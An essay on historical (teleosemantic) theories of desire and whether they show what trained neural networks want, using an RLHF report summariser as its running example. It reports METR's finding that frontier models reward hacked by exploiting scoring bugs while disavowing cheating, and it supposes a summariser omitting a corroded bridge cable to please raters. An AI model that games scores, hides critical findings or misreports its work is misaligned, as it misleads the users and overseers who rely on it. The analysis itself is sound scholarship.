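# Learning-History Accounts of What Trained Neural Networks Want

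## Desire, content and training by gradient descent

A learning-history account of desire is a theory in the philosophy of mind on which what a desire is for depends on the past. An inner state is a desire for water, rather than for something else, if earlier learning or natural selection favoured it for getting the creature water. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed the best-known of these theories in the 1980s, with animals and people in mind. Artificial neural networks also learn, by a procedure that strengthens whatever earned a good score, and some now behave in ways that lead people to describe them as having goals. This raises the question of whether the same kind of theory applies to them and, if so, what it implies about what they want.

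### Content and error

Many mental states are about something. A belief that spring is coming is about spring coming, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. What a state is about is called its content, and a theory of content is meant to explain why a state has the content it does, rather than different content or none.

States with content can misrepresent things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who believes that there is a cat in front of her when there is actually a small fox. Her belief is false because its content is "a cat", and it would be true if its content were "a cat or a small fox". This is a problem for the simplest theory of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it. A fox caused Joan's belief, so on that theory the belief's content includes foxes and she has made no mistake.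 The same reasoning would make every other error impossible. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Engineers use the word "representation" more loosely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that, for them, a representation is an internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation, and they can work without asking what fixes its content. Philosophers do ask this, and the answer matters when someone looks inside a network for its goals. Suppose that a pattern of activity in a network grows stronger whenever a text is one that people would like. It may well also grow stronger when the text is longer or more fluent, and the correlations alone do not settle whether the pattern represents appeal, length or fluency.

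### Belief and desire

A belief and a desire can have the same content. Nora may believe that she will drink tea soon, and she may also want to. The usual way to distinguish beliefs from desires is by "direction of fit". A belief is like a statement, which is wrong if it doesn't match the world, while a desire is like an order, which is fulfilled when the world comes to match it. The literal meaning of this comparison is still disputed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes, but the rough version is enough here.

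A desire's satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that would fulfil it, and it can be quite specific. If Nora wants a cup of tea, she presumably wants to drink one soon, so owning a cup she never drinks, or drinking one ten years from now, would not satisfy her. Even a cup she drank soon might not satisfy her if the tea were stale. Asking what a network wants likewise means asking which states of affairs would fulfil its desires and which would merely look similar. Historical theories of content have dealt mostly with belief-like states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, and the literature on desire-like states is much smaller.

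People also want some things for their own sake and others as means. Nora wants the kettle to boil only because she wants tea, so her desire for it to boil is instrumental. If she wants the tea for its own sake, that desire is intrinsic. The distinction will matter for networks because a network might aim at accuracy only because accuracy tends to please people, or aim at pleasing people only because that tends to get it something else.

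### What a state does and what it is for

According to the most widely held theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This theory fits within functionalism, the doctrine that the type of a mental state depends on the role it plays in a system and not on what the system is made of. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) also uses, is pain, the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing and a desire to be rid of it. Silicon could play that role as well as nerve cells could. A functional description covers what the state does, or would do, in the system as it is now, and leaves out how the state arose.

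"Function" has another sense, which is common in biology. The function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and Joe's pineal gland keeps that function even if damage has stopped it from secreting any. A list of what a gland does is therefore not enough to identify its function. On an etiological theory of function (from the Greek for "cause"), the function comes from history. People have pineal glands because their ancestors' glands secreted melatonin, which helped those ancestors survive and reproduce. A teleofunction account of content applies this idea to the mind, so that what a state is about depends on what it is for in this historical sense.

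The main attraction of the historical view is that it allows for failure. If a state's function is simply some of the things it is now disposed to do, then a state that lacks the disposition also lacks the function, so it cannot fail to perform it. On the historical view, Joan's belief can fail just as Joe's gland can. The contrast is not quite that sharp, because functionalists often speak of a state's *normal* role to allow for illness and damage, though they then have to say what "normal" means.

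The two approaches to desire give different answers in some odd cases. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but it would be absurd to conclude that she wants to. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will lead to a double fault, so even the more careful dispositional theory seems to imply that he wants one. Asking what the state behind the serve is for avoids this result, because producing double faults is not the function of a belief about them. Networks also have many quirks, and it would be useful to be able to say which are aims and which, like the stutter, are not.

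### Representing an aim without having it

A chess player who has worked out her opponent's plan represents his goal in some detail so that she can stop him. The accuracy and richness of that representation don't make it a desire of hers.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a machine's believing that a war has broken out from its having a war as its goal. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active inside a network does not show whether it represents killing humans or refraining from killing them. Finding the complete proposition still does not show whether the network believes it, aims at it or is merely supposing it. His simplest example is a thermostat, which represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal.

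Likewise, a network that has learned from a great deal of human writing may represent its designers' intentions correctly and in detail. That representation can serve as a belief, for example as a premise in predicting how somebody will react to an answer. To be a desire, it would have to steer the network's behaviour towards fulfilling those intentions or, on a historical account, have the function of doing so.

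*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, describes models from several developers that reached impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. The disavowals alone are weak evidence, because a model can learn to give the approved answer about cheating even if that answer has little to do with what happens during a task. Still, METR concluded that the models were capable of understanding what users wanted and seemed misaligned with users' goals, and ignorance does seem a worse explanation. The high scores do not show what the models were aiming at instead.

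Some readers will object to the word "desire" here. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have both, though it allows that someone who defines mental states by the details of human psychology might disagree. Chalmers avoids this dispute by speaking of goals, which do not obviously require a mind. Readers can substitute "goal" for "desire" in what follows with little loss, since the problem of content is the same for both.

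### How training changes a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into numbers, multiplies and adds these through many layers, and outputs more numbers. In a language model, the outputs are probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of one. The multipliers are the network's weights, and large models have billions of them. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, while each input produces its own temporary values, called activations. Chalmers places standing attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, in the weights, and attitudes active at a given moment in the activations. On this view, if a network has lasting desires, training has left them in the weights.

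Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is a single number that is high when the output is far from the target. For each weight, engineers can calculate whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent shifts all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss, then repeats this many times with other examples. Engineers never write a goal into the network, and their intentions affect the weights only through the set-up they choose, the examples they supply and the numbers their measure assigns.

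A language model usually goes through several stages of training by gradient descent. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on demonstrations of the task, so the model learns to continue a request as the demonstrations do.

In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answers instead of copying a model answer. Something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers call the network at this stage a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The score is called the reward, and the aim is now to raise a number instead of lowering one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from "post-training"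 (training after the first stage, such as reinforcement learning) and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more initial training.

### A model that summarises reports

The later arguments use the example of a language model that a company has trained, with the help of human ratings, to summarise reports. OpenAI trained an earlier model of this kind, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers began with pretrained models and fine-tuned them on Reddit posts, using short summaries that the posters themselves had written. They then showed hired labellers pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better, collecting more than 64,000 comparisons. They used these to train a reward model, a second network that takes a post and a summary and outputs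 one number, which is high when a labeller would probably prefer that summary. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to produce high-scoring summaries, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own about 65 per cent of the time, even after a correction for length.

Suppose the report is an inspection of a road bridge, and forty pages in, an engineer records that a main cable has corroded almost through. There are at least four candidates for what such a model might want.

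- It might want the summary the designers intended. They were hoping that someone with only the summary to go on would learn what matters in the report, and so would learn about the cable.
- It might want an accurate summary, one that states nothing the report does not contain. A neat paragraph about drainage and paintwork passes that test without mentioning the cable.
- It might want rater approval, that is, a favourable judgement from the people who rate its work. A rater who skims the opening pages may be very happy with the paragraph about paintwork.
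- It might want a high score from the reward model, which is only an imitation of the raters. If the reward model happens to give extra credit for length, padding will help, even where a rater would have marked it down.

During training, a good summary often delivers all four at once, so it is hard to say which of them the training favoured. The four can differ, though, and Stiennon and colleagues measured some of the differences. The researchers defined quality as how faithfully a summary conveys the post to a reader who sees nothing else, and they trained the labellers to apply that definition. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). In an earlier project, labellers thought highly of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. How closely labellers' approval matches the designers'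 intention therefore depends a good deal on how carefully the designers manage the rating.

How far a reward model's score diverges from people's approval depends partly on how heavily a network is optimised for the score. The larger reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. Light optimisation against an early reward model produced summaries that labellers liked more. With heavier optimisation, their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. A network that had come to want the score would have had no reason to stop increasing it when people began to like the summaries less.

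The claim to be tested is that a network desires whatever its training rewarded. If so, the summariser wants something like rater approval or a high score rather than the summary its designers intended, though it may understand what they intended.

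## How past selection gives a desire its content

If a network desires whatever its training rewarded, that must be because of what some state inside it is for. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the first developed account of such functions in the 1970s. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, which doctors find useful, but hearts are for pumping and not for thumping. On Wright's account, this is because people have hearts because hearts pump, and nobody has one because hearts thump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his analysis as two conditions. The function of X is Z if and only if:

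- Z is a consequence of X's being there; and
- X is there because it does Z.

Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's analysis in *Wright on Functions* (1976) with a counterexample. A scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine through a rubber hose. The hose splits, and he breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The gas escapes because of the split, and the split remains because the escaping gas stopped him from mending it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, so his analysis implies, absurdly, that the function of the split is to let out chlorine. Wright later conceded a similar problem with the case of a man who grips an electrified pole. The current stops him from letting go, so the analysis implies that his grip has the function of letting current run through him.

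Computers can produce similar cases. Suppose a bug in training software happens to switch off the error log. If the log had been working, engineers would have noticed the bug and removed it. The bug therefore persists because it switches off the log, but nobody would conclude that switching off the log is the bug's function.

Wright responded by requiring Z to be a benefit of some kind, which in natural selection means something adaptive. Other philosophers replaced his loose "because" with selection, which gave the selected-effects theory of function. Under Karen Neander's 1991 definition, the function of an organism's part is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and caused the genes for that part to be selected. The split in the hose has no such history. The theory also drops Wright's first condition, which a heart that has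 stopped pumping would fail to meet.

Ruth Millikan's version covers more than organisms. In *The Language - Thought Partnership*, Millikan (2014) explains a thing's "proper function" by what earlier things of its kind did that helped explain why they kept being reproduced or copied. She used to call these "biological functions", but readers assumed they all came from selection among genes. Even a greeting can have a proper function if people keep copying it because of what it does. Neural networks have no genes, so a selected-effects theory has to be about this broad to apply to them.

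*In Defense of Proper Functions* compares Millikan's definition of "function" to the definition of a term in a scientific theory, so it isn't meant to capture what people ordinarily mean by the word. Millikan (2021) calls argument over the one correct analysis "quite pointless". So even if engineers don't usually talk about networks in this way, that is no objection to applying the definition to them. The definition should be applied if a network's states meet it and it is useful to know that they do.

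Functions can change over time. The ancestors of penguins used their forelimbs to fly, but flippers are no longer for flying. Some philosophers therefore think that only recent selection determines a trait's function. If gradient descent is a kind of selection, pretraining might have favoured a state in a model for one effect, and later training might have kept it for another. On this view, the later effect would be the state's function.

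### From function to desire

David Papineau applies this theory of function directly to desires. A desire's satisfaction condition, he writes, is "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". He means that some past selection process favoured the ability to form that type of desire because such desires produced that effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the process may be evolution, in which case the effect helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. It may also be individual learning, in which case the effect was a reward. (Dretske's theory relies on learning too, but starts from what a state indicates.)

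Papineau's rule can be set out as a schema, in which D is a desire and p is some state of affairs. D is a desire that p if and only if:

1. earlier desires of D's type sometimes brought it about that p;
2. a selection process favoured the capacity to form desires of that type because they brought it about that p; and
3. D exists because of that capacity.

"Type" has to mean a kind of inner state that one could identify without already knowing its content, or the schema would be circular.

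Take thirst. In the past, states of this type made animals look for water and drink it. The animals that drank survived, so evolution favoured the capacity for such states, and Nora is thirsty now because she inherited it. Her thirst is therefore a desire to drink. (Drinking also kept her ancestors alive, and it takes a further argument to show that the content is drinking and not survival.)

None of the three conditions requires D itself to succeed. If Nora is lost in a desert, her thirst is still a desire to drink, even if she dies without finding water. Desires also don't have to succeed often. Almost every sperm fails to fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for, because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm exist today. Someone can even have a desire that she never fulfils, provided that similar desires in her ancestors sometimes led to what they were for.

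Millikan reaches a similar result from a theory in which a representation always stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. A belief's consumer can do its job in the normal way only if the world already matches the belief, while a desire's consumer has the job of making the world match the desire. Being fulfilled is therefore one of a desire's functions, though it may have others. A desire for food, for example, also has the function of keeping the creature nourished.

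A single rule matches a whole family of representations to what they represent. In the honey bee's waggle dance, Millikan's favourite example, the length and direction of the waggling run correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. Even if no bee has danced a particular combination of length and direction before, the rule still determines where the other bees should fly.

Papineau's theory also allows a network to understand what its designers intended while wanting something else. He takes the content of a belief to be, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If Nora wants food and a belief sends her to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, since that is what would make the trip a success. Suppose the summariser wants rater approval. It might still hold an accurate belief about what the designers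 intended, because acting on that belief often pleases the raters.

On the schema, the designers' intentions count only if fulfilling them was among the effects that led training to favour the state. Some philosophers might give these intentions a larger role. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use a teleological theory to explain how an AI system's output can attribute a property to something. They say the relevant purpose might come from the designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for the system, or from the humans and the system considered as a whole, but they do not choose among these options.

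Designers' intentions don't seem to be enough to settle what a network wants. If they were, the summariser would want the intended summary however badly it behaved, and reward hacking would only ever be a malfunction. A guide dog's trainers intend it to keep its owner safe, but that doesn't show that the dog wants anything more than a treat. Appealing to designers' intentions would also be circular in a theory meant to explain content in non-mental terms. A less ambitious theory could appeal to them, but it would still need to connect them to a particular state inside the network, one that the designers did not build and may know nothing about.

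### Desires that nobody has had before

The schema does not account for desires that nobody has had before. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Presumably nobody has wanted this before, so no earlier desire of the same type has led to such a burial, and the schema gives John's desire no content.

Papineau could reply that desires have parts. Once some basic desires and beliefs have content, so do the concepts in them, and people can recombine those concepts. John, for example, already has the concepts of burying, magnolias and his phone. This reply is plausible but awkward for Papineau, because his theory starts with whole desires and beliefs. He would need a principled reason to treat some of these as basic and others as built from parts.

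In another reply, Millikan uses the example of an octopus, which can change its skin to match its surroundings. Evolution favoured the mechanism that does this because it hid earlier octopuses, so hiding the octopus is the mechanism's "direct" proper function. If an octopus settles on a blue fishing net, its skin may take on a pattern that no octopus has ever had. Although selection has never favoured this pattern, the pattern still has the function of hiding this octopus against this net, and it derives that function from the mechanism that produced it.

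New desires can get their functions in the same way. Suppose that evolution favoured a mechanism for forming desires for whatever food a person has found good to eat. A traveller tries a fruit that none of her ancestors ever saw, enjoys it, and comes to want more. Given what the mechanism is for and what she has just eaten, her new desire has the derived function of getting her that fruit, so it is a desire for that fruit. The schema therefore needs an alternative to its three conditions. D is also a desire that p if:

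- selection favoured a mechanism for forming desires to suit the circumstances, according to some rule;
- the mechanism formed D by following that rule; and
- in the present circumstances, the rule makes it D's job to bring it about that p.

Some critics think that Millikan's theory cannot give content to new thoughts, or functions to traits that first appear within one lifetime. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff replies that these critics have misunderstood derived functions, and that every selected-effects theory needs such functions.

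A language model may form goals from a prompt in much the same way. Suppose a user asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to Lisbon that lands before noon on Friday. The request produces temporary activations, which steer the model as it searches, compares prices and books. Training never rewarded booking this flight, which may not have existed at the time, but it may have favoured a mechanism, stored in the weights, that turns requests into goals. If so, these activations have the derived function of getting this user this flight. On a historical theory, a network can therefore want something specific that its training never rewarded.

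The network's goal varies with the prompt, but how it varies still depends on the mechanism's rule, which training has fixed. Training may have favoured the mechanism for forming goals that match what users ask for, or for forming goals whose pursuit looks good to a rater. Similarly, the octopus's pattern has to match the net only in ways that a predator can see, so the octopus need not smell like a net. If raters saw only the confirmation message at the end of each task, the mechanism might have the function of forming goals about confirmation messages. The model would then want a convincing confirmation, and would book the flight only as a means to one.

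### Desires that never helped anyone survive

People want many things that have never helped anyone survive. Some want to smoke, some want to die, and some want sunny weather tomorrow, though wanting it does nothing to bring it about. Critics of Papineau, including Berent Enç and Barry Loewer, have offered counterexamples like these.

The desire to smoke is probably the easiest to explain, because Papineau counts learning as a selection process and cigarettes reward smokers despite harming their lungs. The desire for suicide is harder, because nobody learns to want it by being rewarded for doing it. Papineau has to return to the idea that desires have parts. A person has a concept of herself and a concept of death, both of which have been useful in her other beliefs and desires, and she can combine them in a desire that would have been useless to her ancestors. The desire for sunny weather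 can get its content in the same way. This reply is reasonable, but nobody has yet worked it out in enough detail.

On this view, a network doesn't need lungs or offspring to have desires, because learning can give a desire its content even if the reward did the learner no good. The same reply narrows the claim that a network desires whatever its training rewarded, which can now be true only of its basic desires. A network that can recombine concepts might want things that its training never rewarded, or would even have penalised.

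The claim also becomes harder to refute, because whenever a network pursues something that earned it no reward, a defender can say that the desire is derived or composite. To keep the claim testable, the defender would have to specify in advance which desires are basic.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson introduced a more radical objection in 1987. In his thought experiment, particles in a swamp collide by accident and form a perfect physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, has no ancestors or past, and nobody designed him. He talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the two apart. When he gets up and walks to the fridge, he seems to want food. But on the selected-effects theory, nothing in him has a function, so he has no desires.

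Everyone can agree that Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood and that the house he thinks of as home isn't his. But many people find it incredible that he wants nothing at all.

One response is that this reaction comes from habit. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so people get used to assuming that intricate things have functions. Neander argues that this habit misleads them about Swampman. Dretske makes the same point by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his Toyota Tercel, except that its fuel gauge doesn't respond to the fuel. The gauge was never for measuring fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though people are tempted to call it broken.

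This is more convincing about gauges than about minds. Swampman's brain is exactly like Davidson's, and many philosophers would expect him to have the same conscious experiences. If so, it might seem to him that something red is in front of him, and that state already has content. Defenders of the historical view must either deny, as Dretske does, that experience depends only on the present state of the brain, or deny, as Neander and Papineau do, that experience brings content with it. Both denials are hard to accept. But someone who doubts that networks are conscious can set this difficulty aside for them, so a chance network is a less worrying example than Swampman.

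Millikan and Neander also compare the theory with the discovery that water is H2O. There couldn't be water without H2O, though in 1700 it would have been natural to suppose that there could. Likewise, if desires are by nature the products of selection, Swampman has none, though it may seem natural to think he does. Papineau allows that Swampman might have desires, but he takes his theory to be about what desires are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that this concedes too much, because if a creature could have desires without any selection, then desires can't simply consist in a kind of selection. Schulte seems to be right, which leaves the comparison with water as the better reply. That reply works only if there are independent reasons to accept the theory, as there were for accepting that water is H2O.

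### Copied weights and chance weights

Swampman is hypothetical, but people copy trained networks every day. Suppose the company trains its summariser once and then copies the weights to a thousand machines. None of the copies has itself been trained, so one might think that they all lack, as Swampman does, the history that gives a desire its content.

Copies of a trained network are unlike Swampman, who is by definition not a copy of anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied him from Davidson and that his resemblance to Davidson is pure coincidence. Copied weights have their values because training gave those values to the original, so the states in each copy exist because of past selection, as the schema requires. A newborn baby's heart likewise gets its function from what earlier hearts did. So if the original summariser wanted rater approval, every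 copy wants it too.

Counting only recent selection could have a strange result. Suppose the company keeps one copy of a network because customers like it, while a research group keeps an identical copy because it cheats in an interesting way. Each copy is now there partly because of a different effect, so the two might want different things even though their weights are the same. A theory can avoid this result by counting only the selection that shaped the network's internal states, and not the later decision about which networks to keep.

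Suppose a random number generator produced exactly the summariser's weights. This is possible, though astronomically unlikely for a large model. The resulting network would be like Swampman. It would write the same summaries as the trained one and pad them in the same places, but on the selected-effects theory it would want nothing.

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski distinguishes things that a past process optimised from things that merely have the structure one would expect optimisation to produce. A network formed by chance has only the structure. Someone who thinks structure is enough can say that this network has desires, but must also accept that the symbols "1+1=2" would mean something if drifting gas formed them, as it will somewhere given enough space and time. Demski finds a reasonable case both for requiring past optimisation and for accepting structure alone.

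He also suggests that even if content requires a history, Swampman's thoughts might soon acquire it, because his brain would begin to improve them as soon as he looked around. A network formed by chance would not change in this way during ordinary use, because its weights stay fixed, so it would begin to acquire a history only if someone trained it further.

A network is like Swampman, who has no history of selection, only if it arose purely by chance. Suppose that an engineer generates a million small networks at random, tests them all and keeps the best. Their weights arose by chance, as genetic mutations do, but the networks that remain are there because of how they performed. This process looks much more like selection than like Swampman's accidental origin.

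Jerry Fodor has argued that a science of the mind should classify states by what they can cause. On that principle, a trained network and a duplicate formed by chance must have the same desires, because they respond to every input in the same way. Defenders of the historical view reply that biology doesn't follow this principle. If it did, it would count Swampman's kidneys as kidneys but not the failed kidneys of a patient on dialysis.

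Biology does seem to need some historical categories, but it doesn't follow that the study of networks does. The two networks' histories aren't needed to predict what they will write, but they matter for deciding whether the padding in a summary is something the network is aiming at or just a quirk. If the selected-effects theory is right, answering that question requires knowing how the network was trained as well as what its weights are, because the chance duplicate has exactly the same weights.

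## How learning recruits an internal indicator, and what makes it a desire

Papineau and Millikan work out what a state is for from its past effects. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), starts from what a state correlates with and asks how learning can turn that correlation into a belief. He treats desire separately, defining it as whatever makes an outcome rewarding in the first place. This is part of the animal in animal learning, but in machine learning it is usually separate software that is no longer used once the network is trained. Dretske's account therefore poses a problem for the claim that a network desires whatever its training rewarded.

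### The bird and the red pellets

Dretske's basic notion is indication, which holds between two states of affairs when they reliably go together. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of a tree whose fifth ring is wider than the others, which indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. If the tree stood in a dry region, the same ring may also indicate heavy rain that year. So one state can indicate many things, and indication doesn't require a mind. Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, reads Dretske more strictly, so that a sign indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold, given the sign and normal background circumstances. On this reading an indicator can never be wrong, so indication isn't yet representation.

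Learning makes up the difference. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system goes into a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, but at first this state has nothing to do with pecking. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at a pellet, and it tastes good. After this has happened a few times, a causal connection forms between the visual state and pecking. If C is the internal state, F the condition it correlates with and M the movement, Dretske's conditions are:

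1. C-states correlate with F.
2. The animal learns to produce M when it is in a C-state.
3. It learns this partly because C-states correlate with F.

Condition 3 matters most. If the visual state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would seldom have brought food, and the connection would not have formed. Dretske says learning recruits the state as a cause of pecking because of what it indicates, and that this gives it the function of indicating red pellets. Once it has this function, the state can misrepresent things. If the bird sees a red bead, it goes into the same state and pecks, and the state falsely represents the bead as a pellet. Dretske counts such a recruited indicator as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one.

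Training a network can do something similar. Suppose that early in training, the summariser has a pattern of activity that occurs when a sentence states a report's main finding, but the pattern has little effect on what it writes. Summaries that open with the main finding get higher scores, so the updates strengthen the pattern's effect on the first sentence. The pattern now meets the three conditions about as well as the bird's visual state does. It represents a sentence as the main finding, which is something like a belief, but this doesn't establish what the summariser wants.

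Daniel Dennett asked why learning has to establish the connection, when evolution or a designer could do it just as well. Butlin replies briefly that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that a full justification would need more. Trained networks learn, so the requirement doesn't rule them out.

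### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske wanted the content of a belief to help explain behaviour, but nerve signals already seem to explain the movement of the bird's beak. His solution distinguishes two kinds of cause, which Lockery and Stich illustrate with a friend's house where the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The triggering cause is the rising temperature, which bends a metal strip in the thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The structuring cause is whatever led to the thermostat controlling the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend likes to let the dog out in warm weather, or perhaps he wired it up as a joke. Dretske used a more familiar example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, where moving a mouse triggers the movement of a cursor, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

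The sight of a pellet triggers the bird's peck, and a neuroscientist could in principle trace every step from eye to beak. The structuring cause is the past correlation between the bird's visual state and red pellets, which explains why that state now leads to pecking. Similarly, a report triggers the summariser's output, and training explains why the weights turn that report into that summary.

Ludwig doubts that people have learning histories in mind when they explain what somebody did. Someone who became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes could still say he opened the window because he wanted fresh air. This is close to the Swampman objection, and a defender of the historical view can answer it the same way.

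Ludwig also has an objection about timing. The visual state gets the function of indicating pellets only once it causes pecking, so the state's earlier correlation with pellets, not this function, made it cause pecking. A defender could say that citing the function is a way of pointing to the correlation, but Ludwig replies that one might as well cite the correlation directly. He seems to be right. However, his objection is to Dretske's claim that content explains behaviour, and it doesn't affect Dretske's rule for assigning content. One can still use the rule to work out what a network's states represent, provided one doesn't then treat that content as an additional cause of its outputs.

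Other critics complained that Dretske explained only why a type of state causes a type of movement, not how content contributes to each particular movement. In *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), Carrie Figdor argues that extending the metaphysics Dretske already uses for behaviour can fill this gap.

### What makes an outcome reinforcing

A bird that has just eaten its fill may see the same pellets and ignore them, so explaining the peck requires both the visual state and a desire for food.

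Eating a pellet reinforces a bird's pecking, making the bird more likely to peck the next time it sees a pellet. This happens only because of something about the bird, and the same outcome might have no effect on another species. In Ludwig's exposition, Dretske identifies a "pure desire" for an outcome R with the tendency for an indicator to become linked to a movement when that movement produces R. On this view, a desire for R is whatever in the animal makes R reinforce its behaviour.

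In Papineau's theory of learned desires, a state can become a desire for food through learning, because states like it brought food. On Dretske's account, the bird already wanted food before it learned to peck, and this desire is part of why it learned. Through learning, it acquires a belief about pellets and a connection from that belief to pecking. So if training a network is like training the bird, the training doesn't create the desire. High-scoring summaries were reinforcing because of software that the engineers wrote.

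### Objections from conditioning

Dretske models this process on operant conditioning, in which an animal's own movement brings the reward. Lockery and Stich describe a rat that gets food by pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some internal state of the rat that indicates that the light is on gradually comes to control its paw.

Lockery and Stich also checked this picture against the neuroscience of 1989. Researchers had found indicators in the brain, where some activity varies with what an animal sees and feels. They had also found regions where electrical stimulation produces movements such as blinks and scratches. Neuroscientists knew much less about how operant conditioning connects the two. They knew more about classical conditioning, as when Pavlov's dogs got food after a bell whatever they did. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's account fits the neuroscience well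 and could be useful in the study of animals, but is a poor model of human thought.

Ludwig argues that a belief may have no typical movement for learning to attach it to. Suppose Nora believes that a colleague has insulted her. She may do nothing if she is timid, hit him if she is quick-tempered, or spend a month planning his embarrassment. Dretske could reply that learning recruits a belief to play a role alongside other beliefs and desires. Ludwig answers that simple reinforcement no longer explains how this could happen, and that it isn't clear what would.

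Dretske can partly reply by pointing to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts many connections together, so the effects of one pattern can come to depend on which others are active. The summariser's main-finding pattern might lead to one sentence when the reader is an engineer, lead to a different one when the reader is a child, and have no effect when the user asks for a list of dates. Training can therefore produce states with flexible roles. But Dretske's rule may still give those states the wrong content, and it is harder to say which correlation the training exploited when a pattern has so many effects.

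Conditioning can also strengthen behaviour that does nothing to bring about the reward. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* describes a 1948 experiment in which B. F. Skinner gave caged pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. One pigeon took to walking round the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into a corner. Dretske can say that these pigeons wanted food, since food reinforced their behaviour, without saying that the first pigeon wanted to walk in circles. "What training rewarded" can mean either the outcome that reinforced the behaviour or the behaviour itself, and on Dretske's account the animal wants only the outcome.

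### Desire as treating something as a reward

Timothy Schroeder turned Dretske's suggestion into a full theory of desire, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly. According to Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), they hold that to desire P for its own sake is to "constitute P as a reward". A reward here is anything that triggers a particular kind of learning, whether or not anybody has earned it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory, an organism desires P if it uses representations of P to drive this kind of learning.

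Pober describes the learning system as continually estimating how much reward the animal is receiving now and how much it can expect in a moment, then comparing the reward received with the earlier prediction. If the reward is greater than predicted, the system produces a positive learning signal, which makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely in future. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan is learning to dance. His partner approaches, he steps back at the right moment, and she smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then the smile was a reward and he wanted it, presumably because it showed her approval, which he wants for its own sake.

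Schroeder identifies a desire with the system being organised so that representing P would help to produce a learning signal. He does not identify it with the signal itself, because people still have desires when they are asleep. Pober compares a desire to a light bulb connected to a switch, since the bulb is there even when it isn't lit.

The reward theory handles some cases that are difficult for other theories. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn on radios, but he doesn't seem to want to. On the reward theory, he doesn't want to, as long as turning on a radio produces no learning signal in him. The theory also separates desire from pleasure. Tan cites a study of people in hospital for heroin addiction, who would press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for 3.75 milligrams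 of morphine but not for salt water. In a separate study, they rated this dose of morphine as worthless. If a reward need not be pleasant, a network could perhaps have desires without feeling anything.

It also follows that a creature could have desires even if it could neither move nor feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is likely to seem outlandish, but Tan welcomes the result because it makes it easier to see how a machine could have desires.

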